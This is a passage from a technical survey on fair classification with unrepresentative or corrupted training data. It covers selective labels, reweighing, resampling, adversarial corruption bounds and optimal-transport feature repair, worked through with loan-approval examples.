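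Reweighting requires that selection depend only on recorded features and group, so that among people who match on these, those in the sample repay as often as those missing from it. The interview example violates this condition. Applicants with the same record all get the same weight, so their apparent repayment rate stays at 90% however large the weight is.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that the best possible model carries over from the sample to the population if the chance of repaying, given all the recorded features, is the same in both and the model uses the features that explain the selection. Average performance in each group generally does not carry over, so a developer may need to reweight the sample to equalize error rates even if the model's scores need no correction.

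If we assume nothing about how the lender chose whom to approve, any number of the refused applicants might have repaid. In the loan example's approved-only sample, the lender approved 1,000 of B's 2,000 applicants, and 700 of those repaid. B's base rate could therefore be anywhere from 35%, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, to 85%, if all of them would have.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that some rules can still be compared. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each group and fairness by the gap in approval rates, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. To test an existing rule, they fill in each missing outcome as if the rule's decision had been right, which makes the rule as hard to improve on as possible. If another rule still has fewer errors in both groups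 and no wider approval gap, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were. If selection depends only on recorded features and everyone's chance of selection is above some fixed positive minimum, the data determine all the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

**Data on the target population.** A lender that keeps every application can estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to be approved. Police records cover only the people officers stopped, so Kallus and Zhou had to use census data, which did not include suspicious behaviour.

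An analyst with no information about refused applicants cannot tell whether the current policy satisfies equal opportunity. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that the gap in true positive rates between groups is always zero when measured only among accepted people, because the policy approved all of them. Testing a new model only on approved applicants is also unreliable. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such tests systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were across the full applicant pool.

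Reweighting can work only if the sample includes every kind of person. The approved-only sample has nobody in B with a short credit history, so there are no such records to reweight. A developer could use the repayment rate of A's applicants with short histories instead, but the sample would not show whether that rate also applied to B.

Estimates also become unreliable when approvals are very rare. If the earlier lender had approved only 1% of B's applicants who scored 0.6, the sample would contain about five such repayers, each with a weight of 100. By chance there might be three or seven, and the estimated true positive rate would then be 0.63 or 0.42. Capping the weights makes estimates more stable but can bias them. Kallus and Zhou used a cap of 10 in the stop-and-frisk study. With that cap here, five repayers would count as 50 people instead of 500, and the estimate would be 0.91.

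Another option is to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that this distorts the estimated difference in base rates by

r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A,

where r is the fraction of a group that the lender refused and e is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the predictions are ten points too high in both groups, but the lender refused 50% of B and 10% of A. B's estimated base rate is then five points too high and A's only one point too high. Predictions that are equally wrong for both groups can therefore still create or hide a disparity.

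Lenders can also collect some of the missing outcomes by accepting a few applicants they would normally refuse. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proposes a learning algorithm that encourages such exploration. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm performed about as well as one with access to every outcome.

New York City assigns cases to bail judges almost at random, so lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used this to correct for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. They then removed group differences in the model's inputs among defendants who would behave alike if released. The resulting algorithms were more accurate, and they were nondiscriminatory by the paper's definition.

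### When nobody knows what is wrong with the data

All these corrections require some knowledge of how people entered the sample. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study what a learner can achieve without any knowledge of how the data were corrupted. In their model, an adversary controls each record with probability α and may replace it with any invented record. The adversary knows the population, the learning method and all the other records, while the learner receives only the corrupted dataset.

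Konstantinov and Lampert prove that for every learning method there are cases in which it does badly, however much data it has. In these cases, with probability at least 1/2, the method chooses a classifier that is less accurate than the best one available and has a wider gap in approval rates. The excess in the gap is at least

α / (2P(1 − P)(1 − α)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here P is the smaller group's share of the population. With α = 1%, the excess is about 2 percentage points when the groups are equal in size, 11 when the smaller group has a 5% share and 51 when it has a 1% share. For equal opportunity, the corresponding bound depends on how many of all records are positives from the smaller group. If its share is 5% and half of its members are positives, the excess gap in true positive rates is about 20 points.

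The proof uses two populations that look identical after corruption. Both consist mainly of repayers from A and defaulters from B, along with a few applicants of two other types, S and T. In one population, S applicants are repayers from B and T applicants are defaulters from A, and in the other the roles are reversed. The learner must choose between a classifier that approves S and one that approves T. The adversary inserts records of both types with the group and outcome switched, until each type appears equally often as a repayer from B and as a defaulter from A. The learner then receives the same data from both populations, so for at least one of them it chooses the wrong classifier with probability at least 1/2. The wrong classifier approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B.

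A small group is more vulnerable because invented records can make up a large part of it. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 500 of them from B, and α is 1%. The adversary controls about 100 records, nearly all from A. If the adversary turns them all into invented members of B, about a sixth of the records labeled B will be false. A stronger adversary, who could choose which records to replace, could rewrite 100 of B's 500 real records, or a fifth of the group.

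Testing a model's accuracy may not reveal the damage. In another construction, the learner returns the most accurate classifier available, but its gap in approval rates is at least α/(2P) wider than necessary. For a group with a 5% share, that is at least 10 percentage points when α is 1%.

The theorems cover data repair, fairness constraints and adjustments to a model's outputs, but they describe worst cases in which the learner has a limited choice of classifiers. If one of those classifiers approves everyone, the learner can choose it and satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity, though it is useless for deciding who should get a loan. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, with enough data, suitable methods can keep the excess gap in approval rates within a constant multiple of α/P, so the harm is small if the fraction of corrupted records is much smaller than the group's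 share.

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, let the learner replace some of a classifier's decisions with random ones. For demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α, as it is without a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, it can be proportional to √α, which is much larger when α is small. For equalized odds and predictive parity, the adversary can still force a large loss even when α is tiny.

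For predictive parity, they argue that if B's share is about α, the adversary can add a copy of every record in B with the opposite outcome. Approvals in B then appear correct only half the time, and predictive parity forces the learner to make approvals in A equally unreliable. Blum and colleagues' more favourable results concern only accuracy. Their classifiers satisfy the fairness criterion on the corrupted data but may still violate it in the population.

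### Replaced records and missing records

Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds do not show that missing records alone must cause the same harm, because their proof depends on an adversary who adds invented people to the data. Under-representation removes true records, and everyone left in the approved-only sample is a real applicant with a correctly recorded outcome.

Their guarantees for small α do not carry over to missing records either. In the loan example's missing-positives sample, B's repayers make up 5.3% of the records instead of 10%. Because the adversary gains control of records at random, it would have to control at least 47% of them to remove enough of B's repayers to produce this sample. An adversary who could choose which records to replace would need to control only about 5%.

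An analyst who knows how records went missing can recover far more, as in Blum and Stangl's model. Without that knowledge, either fault can leave the analyst with a dataset that fits more than one population. Konstantinov and Lampert note that even a small dataset of verified quality can greatly improve models trained on corrupted data, and developers can use it to check a model's fairness before deployment.

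## Repair by reweighting and resampling

Reweighting changes how much each record counts in training without changing the record itself. A learning algorithm usually selects the model with the smallest total error on the training sample, and an error on a record of weight 2 adds twice as much to that total as the same error on a record of weight 1. With suitable weights, the remaining records can stand in for the missing ones.

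### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a widely used scheme called reweighing. They had biased decisions in mind, such as those of an employment bureau that favoured white men for senior posts, and they wanted training data in which outcomes were unrelated to group. A record from group a with outcome y gets the weight

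w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y).

Here P(a) is the group's share of the records, P(y) is the share with that outcome, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The numerator is what P(a, y) would be if group and outcome were unrelated.

In the loan sample with missing positives, B has 1,500 of the 9,500 records, and 4,500 of the 9,500 are positive. If group and outcome were unrelated, B would have 1,500 × 4,500/9,500 ≈ 711 positives. It has only 500, so reweighing gives each a weight of 711/500 ≈ 1.42. The table compares reweighing with weighting them by 1/β, where β is the fraction of B's positives that remain.

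| Records | Number | Weight from reweighing | Weighted number | Weight using 1/β | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's positives | 4,000 | 0.95 | 3,789 | 1 | 4,000 |
| A's negatives | 4,000 | 1.05 | 4,211 | 1 | 4,000 |
| B's positives | 500 | 1.42 | 711 | 2 | 1,000 |
| B's negatives | 1,000 | 0.79 | 789 | 1 | 1,000 |

Reweighing gives both groups a base rate of 0.474, the rate in the whole sample, although the true rate is 0.5. B still counts as 1,500 people, not 2,000. Both results follow from the formula, which deliberately preserves the size of each group and the total number of positives. Kamiran and Calders wanted a model to make about as many positive predictions as there were positives in the data, since a bank, for instance, can make only a limited number of loans.

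For the same reason, reweighing doesn't change the random-loss sample. That sample has only a quarter of B's records, but both base rates are 1/2, so every weight is 1.

The remaining error in the base rate has a small effect on decisions. B's odds of repaying in the sample are half the true odds, and the weights multiply them by 1.42/0.79 = 1.8, which makes them 0.9 times the true odds. A's sample odds are correct, and the weights multiply them by 0.95/1.05, which is also 0.9. A learner that can use group membership and approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50% will therefore have a true cutoff of 52.6% in both groups. Without weights, the true cutoff would be 50% in A and 67% in B.

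Reweighing gives the same cut-off, 0.526, as the equal-opportunity constraint did when the chances of repaying varied smoothly. The cut-offs match because, if the true base rates are equal and B is a fraction r of the population, reweighing leaves both groups' odds at 1 − r(1 − β) times their true value. The cut-off is then 1 / (2 − r(1 − β)), the same formula as for the constraint.

### Weights of 1/β

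Blum and Stangl change only the weights of B's positives, giving each a weight of 1/β. On average, the weighted error of any classifier then equals its error in the population, so with enough data the learner finds the Bayes-optimal classifier. If negatives are missing too, each record needs a weight of 1 divided by its own retention rate. (Kallus and Zhou's weights for people whom earlier decisions selected follow the same rule, with retention rates that depend on features.)

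Weights of 1/β work even where the constraint fails. In an earlier example, B was 40% of the population, nine in ten of its positives were missing, and nobody had more than a 60% chance of repaying. The constraint led the learner to refuse everyone. Reweighing would also refuse everyone, because it requires a 61% chance of repaying. A weight of 1/β, here 10, on each of B's remaining positives restores the true odds and the right decisions.

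The difficulty is knowing β. Blum and Stangl infer it from group A by assuming that the true base rates are equal. B's odds in the sample are β times its true odds, which are then the same as A's, so

β = (B's odds in the sample) / (A's odds).

In the loan example, this gives (500/1,000) / (4,000/4,000) = 1/2, which is correct.

Suppose instead that B's true base rate is 40%. Of its 2,000 applicants, 800 would repay, and the sample keeps 400 of these and all 1,200 negatives. The formula gives β = 1/3, although the true value is still 1/2. A weight of 3 turns the 400 positives into 1,200, so B appears to have 2,400 applicants and a base rate of 50%. Everyone's odds in B are now 1.5 times too high, and the learner approves people whose true chance of repaying is only 40%. If B's true base rate were 60%, the estimated β would be 3/4, the odds would be too low, and B's applicants would need a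 true chance of repaying above 60% to be approved.

A count of the whole group can replace the assumption about base rates. If the lender knows that 2,000 people in B applied and that only positives are missing, the 500 missing applicants must all be positives. B then originally had 1,000 positives, and half of them remain in the data.

### When equal base rates hide the fault

Blum and Stangl also prove that reweighting works when positives stay in the data with the wrong label. If half of B's positives are labeled negative, B has 500 recorded positives and 1,500 recorded negatives, and giving each recorded positive a weight of 3 matches A's base rate. Among the 1,000 people in B whom the loan classifier approves, 400 have a positive label and 600 a negative one. After weighting, the positives count as 1,200 against 600 negatives, so the learner correctly approves these people. Among those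 it should refuse, the positives count as 300 against 900 negatives, so it refuses them.

The weights restore the correct decisions here but not the correct probabilities. The people who should be approved have an 80% chance of repaying, but the estimate from the weighted data is 1,200/1,800, or 67%.

Reweighting can fail when group B's data has both missing negatives and mislabeled positives. In Blum and Stangl's earlier counterexample, these faults cancel out in B's base rate, so every weight is 1 and the right classifier still only ties with one that rejects everyone in B. Any extra weight on B's positives would break the tie in favor of the right classifier, but an analyst who looks only at base rates would not see the need for it.

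### The cost in precision

Weights can remove a bias, but they cannot replace the information in the lost records. If chance makes one of B's remaining positives unusual, a weight of 2 doubles its influence. Effective sample size measures the resulting loss of precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average, provided the quantity varies about as much among positives as among negatives. In the loan example, B has 500 records of weight 2 and 1,000 of weight 1. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to 3,000, so the effective sample size is 2,000²/3,000, or about 1,333. The weighted sample represents 2,000 people but is less informative than the same 1,500 records would be with equal weights.

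The cost rises quickly as more positives go missing:

| Fraction of B's positives kept | Records of B | Weight of each positive | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,500 | 2 | 1,333 |
| 1/10 | 1,100 | 10 | 364 |
| 1/100 | 1,010 | 100 | 40 |

Effective sample size also matters for training. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a class of regularized models, in which a penalty discourages extreme parameters. For weights scaled to add up to 1, they bound the error due to chance by a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which equals 1 divided by the effective sample size.

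The number of positives matters more for some purposes. B's true positive rate, for example, depends only on its 500 positives. These all have the same weight, so increasing that weight doesn't make the estimate of the rate more precise.

### Duplicating and deleting records

If a learning program does not accept weights, an analyst can copy or delete records instead. Copying each of B's positives once has the same effect on the total error as a weight of 2, and gives B 2,000 rows with the information of about 1,333 records. Deleting half of B's negatives also restores the base rate, but leaves only 1,000 records. The analyst should divide the data before copying, because the model will look better than it is if copies of the same record are in both the training set and the set used to check the model.

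Kamiran and Calders propose two ways to resample. One, uniform sampling, draws records at random, with replacement, until each combination of group and outcome reaches the size that reweighing would give it. For B's positives in the loan example, this means 711 draws from 500 records. About 120 of the 500 (24%) would never be drawn, which is wasteful when positives are scarce. Keeping all 500 and adding 211 copies of randomly chosen records would avoid this.

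Preferential sampling resamples borderline cases. A preliminary model ranks people by their chance of a positive outcome. The analyst then duplicates the disadvantaged group's lowest-ranked positives and deletes its highest-ranked negatives, and does the reverse in the other group. Kamiran and Calders reason that biased decisions mostly affect people near the borderline. If positives are missing at random, however, the method makes borderline applicants in B look like better risks than they are.

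One test of these methods used census records of 48,842 people, in which men were 19 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. A decision tree trained on the unaltered data predicted high incomes for men 16.5 points more often than for women. Preferential sampling reduced this gap to 3.3 points, but accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing kept accuracy high but achieved a less favourable balance overall between accuracy and the gap. Removing the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points, because other features, such as occupation, carried much of the same information.

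### Models that fit the training data perfectly

Reweighting affects a model by changing which errors training penalizes most. A large neural network can often classify every training record correctly, which leaves no training errors to trade off against each other.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the problem using the example of a straight boundary that separates the positives from the negatives. Training usually minimizes logistic loss, a penalty that keeps shrinking as records move further onto the correct side but never reaches zero. If training continues long enough, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest record. Copying a record doesn't change its position, so the widest-margin boundary stays the same. Giving a record a whole-number weight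 is equivalent to copying it, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that training approaches the same boundary with any positive weights.

When a model classifies a record correctly with a large score z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z). Doubling the record's weight doubles this loss, which has the same effect as reducing z by ln 2, or about 0.7. That reduction matters early in training, when scores are small, but becomes negligible as they grow.

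Wang and colleagues therefore replace the exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z. Doubling this penalty has the same effect as halving z, which is a large change at any score. They prove that the widest-margin boundary has an error rate of at least 1/8 in a theoretical setting where one outcome has far more training records than the other but both are equally common at test time. With the slower penalty and large enough weights, close to the cube of the usual ones, the error goes to zero as the sample grows. In their experiments with neural networks, the new penalty improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted logistic loss.

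Stopping training early or penalizing large parameters can also preserve the effect of weights, because both keep the scores from growing without limit. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) notes that methods for improving performance on the worst-off group easily overfit with very large models. The problem is less likely with a small model and noisy outcomes. If applicants with identical records sometimes repay and sometimes default, no model can fit every outcome, so the weights still determine which decision the model learns.

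### From equal base rates to fair predictions

Reweighing aims at demographic parity by making outcomes independent of group in the training data. In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) study how weights affect equalized odds. They mainly use logistic regression. If the model has a separate intercept for each group, the weighted sum of its scores in each group equals that group's weighted number of positives.

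Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility proof started from the same sum, so its conclusion also holds for weighted data. An imperfect model can meet both balance conditions only if the weighted base rates are equal. Yu and colleagues call this equality a necessary condition for equalized odds, and reweighing satisfies it.

They also show that when positives and negatives have equal total weight in every group, the average score of the positives and that of the negatives add up to 1 in each group, though the averages themselves may differ between groups. Their method, FairBalance, equalizes the total weights by weighting each record by the size of its group divided by the number of records in that group with the same outcome. In the loan example, B's positives get a weight of 3 and its negatives 1.5, while everyone in A gets 2. These weights restore the true base rates only because those rates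 are 1/2.

Decisions can still be unfair after reweighting equalizes the groups' base rates. Suppose groups A and B both have a weighted base rate of 1/2 and calibrated scores. In A, half of the people score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In B, 80% score 0.55 and 20% score 0.3. Both groups average 0.5, but approving everyone who scores above 0.5 means approving half of A and 80% of B. The true positive rates are 0.80 in A and 0.88 in B, and the false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.72. Demographic parity and equalized odds both fail because the features separate good risks from bad ones much better in A.

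Yu and colleagues found that, after weighting a dataset of credit card clients, the average scores of actual positives differed by only 0.01 between groups on the training data, but the groups' true positive rates differed by 0.17.

The table gives median test results over 30 random splits for two of the eight datasets. The gap is the largest difference in true positive rate among four groups defined by sex and race.

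| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Reweighing | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| FairBalance | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

FairBalance reduces accuracy more on Adult, where only about 24% of people have a high income. It treats the outcomes as equally common, so the model predicts too many high incomes. FairBalance also did worse than reweighing when Yu and colleagues compared the positives' average scores instead of decisions. Reweighing was in the top rank on six datasets and FairBalance on four.

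These tests assume that the original data are correct and representative. They measure how well weights equalize error rates, not whether the weights recover a population from a faulty sample.

### A comparison under injected bias

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested recovery more directly. They independently varied the shares of the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives that they kept, from 10% to 100%, which gave 100 combinations for each of four real datasets and an artificial one. In other runs they mislabeled up to 90% of the group's positives. They trained a range of fair classifiers on the altered data, tested them on unaltered data, and repeated everything five times.

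Many of the methods became much less accurate or less fair as the damage increased. Three remained stable:

- reweighing;
- adaptive reweighing, which adjusts the weights repeatedly during training to meet a fairness criterion;
- exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models under a fairness constraint and chooses among them at random for each decision.

A method can be stable without being the fairest. Adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient had smaller gaps in error rates than plain reweighing. Logistic regression with no fairness adjustment was also fairly stable, and it was often fairer than methods designed for fairness.

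The cut-off formula may explain why reweighing still works well. If B is 20% of the population and only a tenth of its positives remain, reweighing raises the cut-off for both groups from a 50% to a 55% chance of repaying. Without reweighing, the cut-off for B would be 91%. These figures assume equal true base rates and plenty of data. The experiment also favoured reweighing because it deleted records at random within each combination of group and outcome. A harder test would use records that earlier decisions had selected by their features.

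Sharma and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reweighing, but it is too loose to explain their results. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by that of the largest, which is 1/4 for the loan applicants. With enough data, the expected loss of the trained model is at most 16/α³ times that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, or 1,024 times for the loan applicants. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless the best possible loss is below 0.1%. The number of records required also grows as 1/β², so halving β, the remaining fraction of positives, quadruples it.

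### Correcting group shares before measuring the cost of fairness

Studies of fair classifiers often report how much accuracy a classifier loses under a fairness constraint, compared with an ordinary model. Asiaee and Aryan argue that this comparison is misleading when the training sample has the wrong group shares, because the ordinary model is fitted to the wrong population. A constraint may then seem to improve accuracy only because it happens to give the smaller group more influence. They recommend correcting the shares first.

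Full correction is not always best, because large weights on a small group make the model less precise. Let π be the group's share of the target population, s its share of the sample, and λ the share of the total weight that it receives. Asiaee and Aryan bound the model's excess error by a bias term proportional to (λ − π)² plus a variance term proportional to λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of records inside and outside the group. The bound is smallest at

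λ = (1 − γ)π + γs,

where γ is between 0 and 1. It approaches 0 as both groups' samples grow, and is larger when the group is small or when much the same model suits both groups. Since γ depends on unknown constants, they suggest trying several values and choosing the one that does best on held-out data weighted to match the target population.

B makes up 20% of the population but 5.9% of the records in the random-loss sample, so full correction gives each B record four times the weight of an A record. With γ = 0.25, B gets 16.5% of the total weight, and each B record has about 3.2 times the weight of an A record. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) had already studied this trade-off between bias and variance, and found that adjusting the weights matters most when the whole sample or the minority group is small.

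The accuracy gains in Asiaee and Aryan's experiments are modest. They trained models on Adult data with 10% women and tested them on data with 50%. Accuracy was 82.8% without correction, 83.0% with full correction and 83.1% with shrunken weights. For COMPAS, with Black defendants as the smaller group in training, the figures were 65.2%, 66.5% and 66.8%. When they used only 500 Adult records, about five of them women, full correction lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 81.3%, while shrunken weights raised it to 82.3%.

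Another of their experiments illustrates the misleading comparison. With 1,000 records, 5% of them from women, a model with a demographic-parity penalty was 76.2% accurate and the ordinary model 74.8%, so the penalty seemed to add 1.4 points. But a model with shrunken weights was 77.5% accurate, 1.3 points higher than the model with the penalty.

This result needs some caution because the ordinary model scored 82.3% in the paper's other test with 1,000 Adult records, even though only 1% of those were women, and the paper does not explain the difference. The penalized model also kept its uncorrected weights, so the 1.3-point loss combines the accuracy lost to the fairness penalty with the accuracy lost to the wrong group shares. Correcting the weights in both models gives a cleaner comparison. In the Adult test with 10% women, accuracy was then 83.1% without the penalty and 78.5% with it,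 a loss of 4.6 points.

The shrinkage formula covers only proportional under-representation and assumes that the analyst knows the target shares. Large weights of 1/β on a few positives also make estimates less precise. Shrinking those weights may help, but the formula does not give the right amount of shrinkage for them. Missing positives change the mix of outcomes within B, so a smaller weight would only partly correct B's base rate.

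## Repair by transforming features

An analyst can also repair the data by changing the feature values, moving each group's values toward a common distribution so that they no longer predict group membership. The recorded outcomes usually stay the same. Like reweighing, this repair is meant to achieve demographic parity, but it also removes differences between the groups' features, which reweighing can leave in place.

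### Matching ranks

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from a doctrine in US law, under which a selection process has disparate impact if it looks neutral but has very different results for different groups. To prevent this, the method repairs one numerical feature at a time. It finds each person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

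In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, and the score no longer reveals sex.

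The analyst can also stop partway. If λ is the degree of repair, from 0 to 1, then

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × fully repaired value.

With λ = 1/2, the woman gets 687.5 and the man 562.5, which halves the distance between them.

Full repair can lower accuracy slightly or reduce it to chance. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so 50% is no better than chance. Repairing the Adult census data by sex lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72%, while repairing the German credit data by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the datasets themselves.

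Repairing features one at a time can also miss differences in how they combine. Suppose half of each group has a long credit history and half has a high income. In group A everyone has both or neither, while in group B everyone has exactly one. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, yet the two features together identify everyone's group.

### Optimal transport

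Optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another, can handle several features at once. The analyst chooses how to measure the change to a record, usually as the squared distance between its old and new values. A transport plan lists how much of each value in A goes to each value in B. The plan must move all of A's distribution and reproduce B's exactly. The optimal plan does this with the smallest total change.

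Suppose three people in A have the values 2, 4 and 6, and three in B have 1, 2 and 3. If they are paired in order, the squared differences add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If they are paired in reverse, the total is 1 + 4 + 25 = 30. For a single feature, matching ranks always gives the smallest total, so rank-based repair with two groups is a special case of optimal transport. The analyst then repairs the data by moving both members of each pair to their midpoint, which gives 1.5, 3 and 4.5 in both groups. This halfway distribution is a Wasserstein barycentre. If the groups differ in size, the transport plan may split a record among several partners, and the analyst uses the partners' weighted average.

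A plan of this kind covers only the records used to compute it, but a lender also needs to repair the features of new applicants. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) extends the plan to new people with a smooth function, assuming that their features follow the same distribution as those in the original records. It also recounts a theorem, published by Gordaliza and others in 2019, that the accuracy lost through full repair is at most a constant times a measure of the distance between the groups' original distributions. The loss is therefore small if the groups were already similar.

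*Optimal Transport for Fairness* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024) learns the repair from a small dataset that records group membership and applies it to a much larger archive. Each group has its own transformation, so the analyst must know or estimate the group of everyone in the archive.

### Why a small group breaks the method

Suppose an analyst estimates the distribution of men's test scores from only ten men. The average of ten scores will typically be off by about 16 points. Suppose it comes out at 384 instead of 400, and the analyst gets everything else right. The common distribution then averages 467. A man who scores 400 is average, but he appears to be 0.32 standard deviations above average, so the repair gives him 467 + 0.32 × 75 = 491, while an average woman gets 467.

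The repair therefore leaves men 24 points ahead of women on average. With a thousand men in the sample, the typical error would be a tenth as large and the gap only 2.4 points. Repairing more people does not average the error out, because every man goes through the same faulty transformation. Checking the original ten men would not reveal the error either, since their repaired scores average 467.

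Small samples also cause problems for related uses of transport. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses transport to correct predictions instead of features. On a law school dataset, strict correction with few records increased the prediction error without making the groups more alike, but the results became stable at about 500 records. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026) studies transport plans that must satisfy a fairness constraint, and bounds the error in a plan's measured fairness by a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the number of records in each group.

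### Sampling until each subgroup is learned

Langbridge and colleagues address the problem in their paper on representation bias by using the data to determine how many records each subgroup needs. They divide people by a protected attribute, such as sex, and an unprotected one, such as education, and collect records of each combination separately.

Each new value in a subgroup divides the feature's range into finer intervals. The analyst tracks how much the latest record changes the estimated probabilities of these intervals and the uncertainty about them, and stops sampling when a smoothed version of this change falls below a threshold, 0.01 in most of the experiments. Features with few distinct values need fewer records. The estimate starts from a rough guess, which has so little weight that the records outweigh it almost immediately. In the tests, a poor guess led to more sampling rather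 than stopping too soon.

If this rule requires 500 records from a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 10,000 records would be too small, because it would contain only about 200 from that subgroup.

The transport step uses a grid of points halfway between neighbouring observed values. Suppose a new person in B has the value 52, between grid points at 50 and 60. The program assigns the person to 50 with probability 0.8 and to 60 with probability 0.2. It then draws a partner from A at random, using the probabilities in the transport plan, and takes the midpoint between the assigned grid point and the partner's value. If the grid point is 50 and the partner's value is 70, the repaired value is 60. Because both the grid point and the partner are chosen at random, two people with identical records can receive different repaired values.

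The analyst repairs the data for each education level separately. Langbridge and colleagues regard unequal access to education as a societal problem that data repair should not correct, and they aim to remove only the link between sex and features among people with the same education. This does not ensure demographic parity overall. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have degrees, and a model approves 70% of graduates and 30% of everyone else, it approves 54% of group A and 46% of group B.

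### Dependence and damage

They measure the dependence between features and group by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. It is zero if the distributions are identical. Because its value depends on which distribution comes first, they average both orders, and then average over education levels. Their main result is the ratio

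Ê = dependence after repair / dependence before repair.

A value of 0 means the repair removed all dependence, 1 means no improvement, and anything above 1 means the repair made the groups easier to tell apart.

Giving everyone the same value would achieve perfect independence, but it would also remove all the information in the feature. Repair therefore needs a second measure, damage, which is the divergence between each subgroup's original and repaired distributions, averaged over subgroups.

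In one simulation, Langbridge and colleagues reduced the share of one unprotected group from 50% to 2.5%, keeping the two protected groups equally common within it. Damage and the dependence remaining after repair hardly changed. A version without the stopping rule performed worse even when the shares were nearly equal. This stability is largely built into the method, because the stopping rule continues sampling until even the rarest subgroup has enough records.

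Another simulation gave each subgroup a mixture of two distributions, with subgroup shares from 12% to 42%. On new records, the logarithm of Ê averaged −5.4 with the new method and −4.2 with the same researchers' earlier method. If these are natural logarithms, about 0.5% of the original dependence remained with the new method, compared with 1.5% with the earlier one. The new method did more damage, at 0.43 compared with 0.33.

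For the Adult data, they used sex as the protected attribute and compared their method with geometric repair, the transport version of Feldman and colleagues' method. Geometric repair cannot repair new records. The table gives Ê for three features.

| Feature | Geometric repair, original records | New method, original records | New method, new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.137 |
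| Capital gain | 0.222 | 0.137 | 0.210 |
| Capital loss | 3.106 | 0.564 | 0.302 |

Geometric repair tripled the dependence of capital loss on sex, while the new method nearly halved it. Most people in the Adult dataset report no capital loss, so the original dependence may have been small, which would make these ratios unstable. Geometric repair may also have turned zeros into slightly different values for men and women by averaging over several partners. Geometric repair did slightly better on age, although Langbridge and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the others when representation bias is present.

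The comparison also favours the new method, because the older methods received samples of the same total size but with the subgroups in their original proportions. The improvement therefore comes from both a better sample and a different transport step, and an analyst with a fixed archive would benefit only from the transport step. The smallest subgroup in Adult, women with no more than a high school education, makes up 14.6% of the data, so the experiment did not test extremely rare subgroups. Langbridge and colleagues also did not train any classifiers on the repaired data, so the results do not show which fairness criteria a model would meet or how accurate it would be.

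The remedy requires more records of rare subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 1.25% of the population and needs 500 records, a random sample must include about 40,000 people. More sampling doesn't help if the records don't represent the subgroup accurately.

### What independence from group guarantees

If the repaired features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only those features approves the same fraction of each group and so satisfies demographic parity.

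Features with no information about group do not guarantee equal opportunity. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, point out that true positive rates can still differ as much as possible. Suppose half of each group has a high score and half a low one, and the repayers are the high scorers in group A and the low scorers in group B. A lender that approves high scorers approves half of each group, but all of A's repayers and none of B's.

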